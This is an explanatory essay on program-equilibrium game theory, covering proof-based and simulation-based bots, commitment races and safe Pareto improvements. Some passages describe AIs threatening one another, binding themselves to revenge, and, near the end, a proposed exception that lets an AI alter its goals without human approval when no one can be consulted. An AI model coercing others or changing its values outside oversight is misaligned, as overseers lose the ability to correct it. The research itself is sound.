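Some programs, such as RaifBot, are hard to verify because they cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that FairBot defects against RaifBot while RaifBot cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and RaifBot gets 0.

The proof uses the symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into RaifBot, and turns any proof about the pair into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. So if both programs have the same limit, their searches succeed or fail together, and they take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, which means both searches fail. RaifBot does cooperate, but FairBot can't prove this within its limit.

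Proving that a search fails can take more symbols than the search covers. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. So if the axioms are sound, the search fails and the program defects. No proof of at most *k* symbols can show that it defects, because the search would have found that proof.

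This matters for programs that try to improve on FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, and compare it to infecting one's friends with a cold to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against the program that always cooperates, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

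To check how its opponent treats unconditional defectors, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and an inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that one. When both of PrudentBot's searches have a limit *k*, it is an open question whether two PrudentBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues trace this to the unsolved problem of whether a system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length *n*. If it can't, the two PrudentBots get 1 each, because neither can verify the other's extra check within the limit.

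### Simulation with a small chance of cooperating outright

A program can also run its opponent and copy what it does, instead of looking for proofs. If both programs do this, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result.

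When two of these programs play each other, each cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other, which may start a further simulation. The probability of exactly *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, so the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε, and the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on outwards, so both players always cooperate.

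To see why defecting doesn't pay, suppose one player cooperates with probability *q* and the other, independently, with probability *r*. The first player's average payoff is

1 + 2*r* − *q*.

A grounded FairBot facing this player has *r* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so the payoff becomes

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is below one half, this is highest at *q* = 1, where it equals 2. The table shows the loss for different values of ε.

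| ε | Expected nested calls between two copies | Payoff to an opponent that always defects | Grounded FairBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

At ε = 0.6 the program examines its opponent so rarely that defecting against it yields a higher payoff than cooperating. At ε = 0.01 a defector gains almost nothing, but two copies of the program need an average of 99 nested calls to reach cooperation, compared with 4 at ε = 0.2.

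Simulation works on opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But simulating a program takes at least as long as running it, so a weak program can't simulate a strong one that runs a long calculation, though it might still find a short proof of the calculation's result. The grounded FairBot also shares FairBot's fault of cooperating with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld discussed this fault and ways to avoid it on the AXRP podcast in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

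Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that a grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other in equilibrium. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, the proof-based program finds it and cooperates. The grounded program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying the proof-based program's move. Its cooperation is therefore true if it is provable. Because this implication can itself be proved, Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of the grounded program's cooperation exists.

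With three players, the method may never halt. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, which gives an average of about 613 simulations in the tenth generation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating just one randomly chosen player isn't always an adequate alternative. In its example, everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate. The second or third player can get 11 by defecting alone, and a defector gets less than 6 only if both other players punish it. Suppose the third player defects to punish the second. If the first player simulates only the third, it sees the defection but can't tell whether the third is cheating or punishing.

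Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and takes this count as its depth. At depth 0 it acts without simulating anyone. At any other depth it simulates all the programs at every lower depth, by removing numbers from the front of the sequence. The depth falls with each call, so the process halts with probability 1. At depth 3 a program makes 63 calls altogether, or 9 if it stores the results instead of recomputing them.

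Cooper and colleagues use this method to sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based method can do this in every game. Such methods can still do it in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in Cooper and colleagues' example.

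### One-shot games as repeated games

The grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the repetition takes place in simulations. A simulated program has no way to determine how many levels of simulation are above it, so it can't defect only in the real game.

Demski argues that every one-shot game is a repeated game in logical time. An agent predicts the outcome from similar games small enough for it to work out, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. It can then respond to those earlier games as it would to earlier rounds.

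*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* analyzes FairBot using a method for calculating what proof-searching programs do. The method goes through a series of imaginary rounds and treats a statement as proved if it was true in every earlier round. In the first round there are no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as proved. FairBot therefore cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating until its opponent defects, after which it always defects. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger.

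| Programs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| FairBot and an unconditional defector | Only FairBot cooperates | Both defect | Both defect |
| RaifBot and RaifBot | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot and RaifBot | Only FairBot cooperates | Only RaifBot cooperates | Only RaifBot cooperates |

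The last column gives the programs' actual behaviour, including the odd result for FairBot and RaifBot. The rounds also show why PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot cooperates with the unconditional defector in round 1, so it doesn't defect in every round, and adding the axiom amounts to ignoring round 1.

Waiting can prevent mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot, which defects for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperates only if its opponent was already cooperating when the wait ended. If the wait is long enough, WaitFairBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with any program of their type that defects against an unconditional defector, because that program is already defecting by the time the wait ends.

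Thinking of the game as repeated doesn't by itself lead agents to cooperate. An agent that uses a logical inductor can learn from thousands of smaller games and still choose its act by the payoff of the present game alone. Two such agents end up defecting. To cooperate, an agent must choose a policy that makes its own act depend on how the other player tends to behave. (Repeated games also have many equilibria, some of them very bad, so two updateless agents face the further problem of settling on the same one.)

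### NicerBot and its margin

An agent that works with probabilities instead of proofs needs a different version of FairBot. It could cooperate with exactly the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. But if two such agents each expect the other to cooperate 30% of the time, both will, and neither has reason to revise its forecast. NicerBot therefore adds a small margin to this probability. If the margin is 5 percentage points, it cooperates 35% of the time when it expects 30%. If two NicerBots play each other and each keeps updating its forecast to match the other's behavior, both rise step by step to 100% cooperation.

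*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests NicerBot as a plausible result when two policy selectors play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but says that it isn't an equilibrium, because a player can gain by sometimes defecting against it. Under the payoff formula, a player that always cooperates with a NicerBot with a 5-point margin gets 2. A player that cooperates 95% of the time still gets full cooperation in return, so it gets 1 + 2 − 0.95 = 2.05, while the NicerBot gets 1.9. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* also lists this among NicerBot's problems.

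The grounded FairBot doesn't leave this gap, because it cooperates fully only with an opponent that cooperates fully. At ε = 0.05, it would cooperate 95.25% of the time with an opponent that cooperated 95% of the time, and that opponent would get 1.955. But the grounded FairBot must be able to run its opponent, and a policy selector may have only a forecast. Demski thought that policy selectors might still stay close to NicerBot, and expected the game to change a great deal if the two sides chose their policies at different stages of thought.

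### Choosing weaker reasoning in order to be understood

A strong reasoner can also make itself easier to verify by giving up some of its strength. Alex Mennen considered two agents, one of which has axioms strong enough to prove that the other's are sound. The weaker agent can't prove the same about the stronger one's axioms. Mennen suggested that the stronger agent should use a third system for any reasoning it wants the other to rely on, one weak enough for the weaker agent to prove sound.

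The weaker agent must also know that the stronger one has restricted itself. Mennen proposed that the stronger agent decide on the restriction quickly enough for the weaker one to simulate the decision. As in policy selection, the stronger agent makes a simple choice early and leaves the harder work for later.

Mennen also applied the idea to the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the predictor wants the agent to take one box, but uses axioms the agent can't show to be sound. The predictor can commit to a weaker system that the agent trusts, run the agent, and forecast that it will act the same way again, which takes very little logic. The agent simulates the predictor only as far as the commitment, concludes that the forecast will be right, and takes one box. The agent must also use little enough of its computing power for the predictor to be able to run it.

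Restricting oneself in this way has a drawback when an agent must remain understandable for a long time. In another of Mennen's examples, an agent builds a series of successors and wants to prove that each one reasons soundly. Each successor must use a weaker system than the last, so the series can be astronomically long but not infinite. The agent can leave notes for its successors, labelled with the strength of the system it used to check them, and a successor can accept any note checked in a system weaker than its own. But the agent can't leave a usable note that the successor's own system is sound, because checking that requires a stronger system than the successor has.

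An agent also has to know when the restriction is worthwhile. One reader asked Mennen how an agent could tell that another agent with more limited reasoning existed. If there is none, the agent has weakened itself without benefit. Even if there is one, the weaker proof system may be too weak for the agent's own checks. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic alone for both of its proofs, it could not prove that a copy of itself would defect against an unconditional defector, so two such PrudentBots would defect against each other and get 1 each instead of 2.

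## When both sides want to decide first

A player who is easy to predict can sometimes gain at the other player's expense. In the number game, a person and a machine each write a number and are paid that many dollars, but only if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. If the machine predicts that the person will write *x*, its best reply is 10 − *x*, so the person gains a dollar by raising *x* by one, up to 9. If the person writes 10, the machine gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein compare the person's advantage to that of moving first.

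The advantage disappears if both players try to take it. Any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, so the rules of the game don't determine who should get more. If each player writes 9 and expects the other to adapt, the total is 18 and neither gets anything.

### Chicken with numbers

Chicken shows how large this gamble is. Each driver can bind itself early, for instance by throwing its steering wheel out the window, or wait to see what the other does. A driver that waits will swerve if the other has bound itself. If both wait, we assume that both swerve. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

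| | Other driver waits | Other driver binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binds itself | 4 | −10 |
| Agent waits | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other driver binds itself. Binding is then worth

4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*,

and waiting is worth

3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*.

Binding is better only if *p* is below 1/12, or about 8%.

If both drivers wait, each gets 3, but this is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 4 by binding itself while the other waits. In two equilibria, one driver binds itself and the other waits. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, each driver binds itself with probability 1/12 and gets about 2.83 on average, so the option of binding leaves both slightly worse off.

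The losses are much larger if the drivers misjudge each other. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will bind itself, each expects 3.3 from binding and 2.9 from waiting, so both bind themselves and get −10. Drivers also lose when their errors cancel out on average. If half of all drivers put the probability at 5% and the other half put it at 15%, the first half bind themselves and the second half wait. The true probability is then 50%, and the average payoff falls to −0.5.

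A driver could improve its estimate by studying the other driver, but it can't commit early while still studying. If it learns the other driver has already gone ahead, its highest possible payoff is 1.

One argument for patience, from a 2009 LessWrong discussion, is that an agent deciding to think less should consider that similar opponents may be deciding the same thing. Suppose that, with probability *c*, the other driver reasons exactly as the agent does and so makes the same choice, and that otherwise it waits. Binding is then worth 4 − 14*c* to an agent that takes this into account. Waiting is worth 3, so it is better if *c* is above 1/14, or about 7%. This argument restrains functional reasoners who expect to meet others like themselves, but not causal reasoners or agents that bind themselves before considering how similar the other driver might be.

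### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) named this kind of situation a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. Each agent gains by committing before the others do, and so before it has thought enough. As with logical time, "before" need not mean earlier by the clock, because an agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about when it chooses.

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. The first to make a commitment can therefore control much of what the others do. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so these agents also have a reason to become updateless as early as possible.

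Even commitments meant for self-defence can clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Suppose *A* and *B* are dividing ten litres of fuel, and *B* can't use more than five. The Nash solution gives them five litres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives *A* 6⅔ litres and *B* 3⅓. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, each will see the other as a bully and they will fight over the difference.

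One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they face pressure to commit early before they become that capable. Each agent benefits from binding itself sooner, even though all of them would benefit if everyone learned more first. A second objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people do fight, especially where no government restrains them, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are, or care less about their reputation. A program can also bind itself to endless revenge by changing its code, which others can read to verify the commitment.

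A third objection is that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other arguments for acting hastily, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

One reader pointed out that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't know about it. In Chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold can't see the other throw away the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by doing it. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because the wearer has decided to act on prior beliefs, hoping the other driver will notice and adapt. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they crash.

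Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. Among people who can't deceive each other and never act against their own interests, anyone who becomes disposed to carry out threats can exploit the rest. The others can protect themselves by becoming disposed to ignore threats. In Parfit's story, a slave on a desert island wins freedom this way from a master who has a bomb. The master then forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. An updateless agent would also refuse and die, but it would consider the refusal rational.

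### Two updateless agents

An updateless driver that settles on going straight does well against one that works this out and swerves. When both drivers are updateless, the result is what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision" in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Each driver wants to fix its policy first and have the other respond to it. Each also wants to know how the other will respond, but it wants to choose its policy before it learns anything that might weaken its position.

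The race also makes the decision harder, because each agent has to choose a whole policy instead of a single act, and must do so faster and in a way simple enough for the other agent to predict. Demski compares the two agents to people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's.

Learning from earlier games, real or imagined, would help the agents predict each other, but it would also turn their single game into a repeated one. By game theory's folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in a repeated game, including some bad ones. In the Chicken game above, the drivers could get stuck in a pattern where both wait for six rounds and crash on the seventh. Each gets 8/7, or about 1.14, per round on average. If either departs from the pattern, the other binds itself in every later round, and the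 one that departed then gets only 1 per round. Neither gains by departing if both care enough about the future.

The agents could avoid this if they judged policies from the same prior and knew that they did. A single updateless agent coordinates with itself in this way, but two agents may have different priors. People who have lived in the same world for a long time share many beliefs because they have learned similar things. Demski points out that updateless agents set aside what they have learned, so they lose this reason to expect their beliefs to match.

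Even agents that share a prior might make aggressive commitments. Suppose every agent chooses its commitments without knowing whether it will be strong or weak. If the shared prior implies that some strong agents would gain more from aggressive commitments than the weak would lose, the agents would make them.

Slepnev concluded from Demski's post that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because how well a strategy does depends on who else is playing. Another commenter supported this by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, no strategy is the best reply to all of them. Demski accepted the argument but thought it took too much for granted, since the idea of a Nash equilibrium already assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

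### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Suppose two players have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. The first thinks $5 each is fair, and the second demands $6. Yudkowsky would have the first player accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns just under $5 on average. The second player then gains nothing by asking for more than $5, however early it commits.

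The same rule protects the machine in the number game. If the machine leaves room for a 9 slightly less than five-ninths of the time, the person does better by writing 5. In Chicken, a driver whose opponent has bound itself could go straight with a probability slightly above 1/14. Binding would then be worth slightly less than 3, the payoff when both wait.

This deters only players who take the rule into account before binding themselves. If the other driver is already bound, the rule lowers the agent's own payoff from 1 to about 0.21. The other driver may have committed because it expected to meet agents that always give way. That commitment could have been sensible given its early beliefs, even if it turns out badly against this agent.

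In reply to Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be rational in that sense. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Dai thought even the best agents might simply try to win the race as cleverly as they could. Yudkowsky granted that there was a structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

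Soto objected that the other player can also use Yudkowsky's method and punish the agent according to how far the agent's idea of fairness is from its own. This gives the agent a reason to adopt the other player's idea. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents won't reward each other for trying to be one level cleverer, and would turn down poor offers from anyone who tried. Soto replied that turning down an offer costs the agent money too, and that refusing to reward cleverness is itself a standard of fairness, which other agents may not share.

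Greater intelligence doesn't clearly settle this disagreement, because the game gets harder as both players improve, as Soto's comparison with Go suggests. If a superintelligence's early beliefs imply that most others will simulate it and adapt to it, it has a reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky's answer works well among agents that expect each other to use it, but nobody has shown that capable agents must come to expect this.

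*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes a different part of the argument, the claim that agents must hurry. It argues that an agent has only two deadlines. The agent must commit before it simulates the others and sees their commitments, and before it has thought so long that they can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, so both sides have time to choose moderate demands.

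The post also describes how to keep a small clash from becoming a disaster. Two sides divide a pie, and each commits to a demand without looking at the other's. If both demand 51%, each starts with half. Each side then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own final share falls short of 51%, so each ends up with 47%. In general, if both demand *d* percent, where *d* is between 50 and 66⅔, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent.

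| Share each side demands | Share each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 66⅔% or more | 0% |

The second penalty is needed because the first doesn't discourage greed. With the first alone, a side could demand 70%, hoping that the other had asked for only 30%. If it was wrong, it would still keep 49%, the most it could have got with a modest demand.

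Four days after publication, the post's writer reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent that had bound itself without foreseeing the exception. This saves the agent from some fights without encouraging opponents to bind themselves, because it applies only to those it couldn't have influenced. But if agents generally make this exception, an opponent that binds itself without foreseeing it wins. The writer still thought the penalties might work when the two demands overlap only slightly.

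A commenter on the post had suggested why such opponents might lose anyway. An agent that makes itself as unyielding as a rock has chosen to do so, and refusing the rock's demand punishes that choice. If many rocks were once greedy negotiators, others will learn to suspect all rocks. A commenter on Demski's post similarly proposed that in Chicken, the agent should swerve for a driver who was always mad but crash into one who became mad to exploit it, since expecting a crash would have stopped that driver from becoming mad. For this to work, the agent must be able to tell the two drivers apart and must keep treating the other's choice as something it can influence, even after it has proved what that choice is.

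### Commitments that can be withdrawn

Letting agents withdraw their commitments before they become final could make the race less dangerous. The proposal relies on a shared registry, perhaps run by an international body, that records when each agent makes a commitment. No commitment becomes final until a fixed period has passed. Before then, each agent submits an encrypted decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals the decision only after the period ends. A later agent may make its decision depend on an earlier agent's, but not the other way round.

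Suppose Alice commits herself to going straight one second into a game of Chicken. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the proposal, both have a minute to reconsider. Bob can submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine", while Alice submits "I keep mine". Alice goes straight and Bob swerves. The delay also gives them time to find a better deal. If a crash costs each of them 100, swerving costs Bob 20, and going straight past him gives Alice 10, Bob could offer to stop the game, admit that Alice is the braver driver, and pay her 1. This would leave Alice with 11 and Bob with −1. (Alice's decision would then have to depend on Bob's later one, so the proposal has an extra rule that lets Bob allow this.)

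Encryption prevents Alice from using the waiting period to start a second race. If she could show Bob early that she would never withdraw, she would have made a binding commitment before the period ended. The proposal therefore lets anyone who learns early whether she will withdraw cancel her commitment. She might still avoid this by paying a trusted third party to submit the decision for her.

The arrangement assumes that agents can't easily bind themselves outside the registry. It also assumes that Bob backs down once he knows he was second, but he might go straight anyway to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The registry helps little when agents influence each other only by predicting each other, because it records clock time and these agents have no shared record of logical time.

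Agents without a registry might try a simpler conditional commitment. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may do it. Each could instead commit to demanding 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI may prefer an unconditional commitment because it expects others to exploit the exception by making high demands.

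### Rewarding procedures one judges fair

Some agents might do better to choose their whole way of deciding based on how others will respond to it. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play Chicken. Alice's program first tries to agree with Bob's on an outcome that both judge fair, much as two FairBots verify each other's cooperation. If this fails, it keeps Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would have got from the outcome Alice considers fair, and reduces it more the further his program departs from that outcome. Within that limit, it does the best it can for Alice. Bob then has a reason to write a program that plays his part in Alice's preferred outcome and to make this easy to verify.

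Such a program can safely learn that Bob's program always goes straight, because this won't make it swerve every time. But if Bob has written a program of the same kind that uses a different standard of fairness, each program punishes the other. In the $10 example, a player who thinks $6 is its fair share may keep demanding $6 from someone who accepts only about five times in six. The first player gets about $5 on average and the second about $3.33, so they lose $1.67 between them. This is much better than a war, so the method may be worthwhile even if the players' standards differ a little.

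Kokotajlo later suggested a related safeguard, in which an agent refuses any deal it recognises as exploitation. It could also keep learning in general while putting off detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. This would give it time to develop good bargaining principles before it learned anything that could be used to pressure it. The agent would still need to know early which thoughts to postpone. And even if its refusal to give in keeps others from profiting from their threats, an agent already committed to a threat could still carry it out.

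### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make their conflicts less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. The agenda gives two main examples of these improvements.

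The first is simulated conflict, in which two agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The second is a surrogate goal, in which an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new, unimportant thing, such as a particular painting, than about the agent's original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the painting. The successor gives in as often as the original agent would have, so the threatener loses nothing, but if the threat is carried out, only the painting is destroyed.

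Making conflict less harmful can also make agents more willing to risk it. In the Chicken game above, suppose a fallback gives each driver 1 instead of −10 when both have bound themselves. If they still bind themselves with probability 1/12, their average payoff rises from about 2.83 to 2.91. But if they take the fallback into account, binding is worth 4 − 3*p* and waiting is worth 3 − 2*p*, so binding is better whenever *p* is below 1. Both drivers then bind themselves and get 1 each, compared with an average of about 2.83 without the fallback.

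For this reason, agents might agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if the others don't raise their demands. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. A driver that binds itself against everyone because it expects the fallback to protect it meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

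Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies these incentives for agents that submit programs to play games such as Chicken. The paper gives conditions under which each agent prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The results assume that agents commit independently, that each can verify how another's program would have responded to different programs, and that agents don't expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do.

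The first assumption is a serious limitation in a commitment race, where each agent hopes its commitment will influence the others' commitments. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption, but the researchers still have to check that work.

The agenda recommends against both committing to everything early and always waiting. If agreement is harder to reach once one side has moved first, an agent that waits too long may lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement. An agent may also need to adopt a surrogate goal before it sets any bargaining demands. An agent with the goal will suffer if someone carries out a threat against it, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the agent sets its demands before adopting the goal, it can make reckless demands and leave its successor to face the threats.

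Other early commitments can rule out these improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. But warning AIs against hasty commitments could make them delay the commitments that a safe Pareto improvement needs.

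According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers had published initial tests of whether AI models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. They were also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about such improvements, but a staff shortage was slowing the work.
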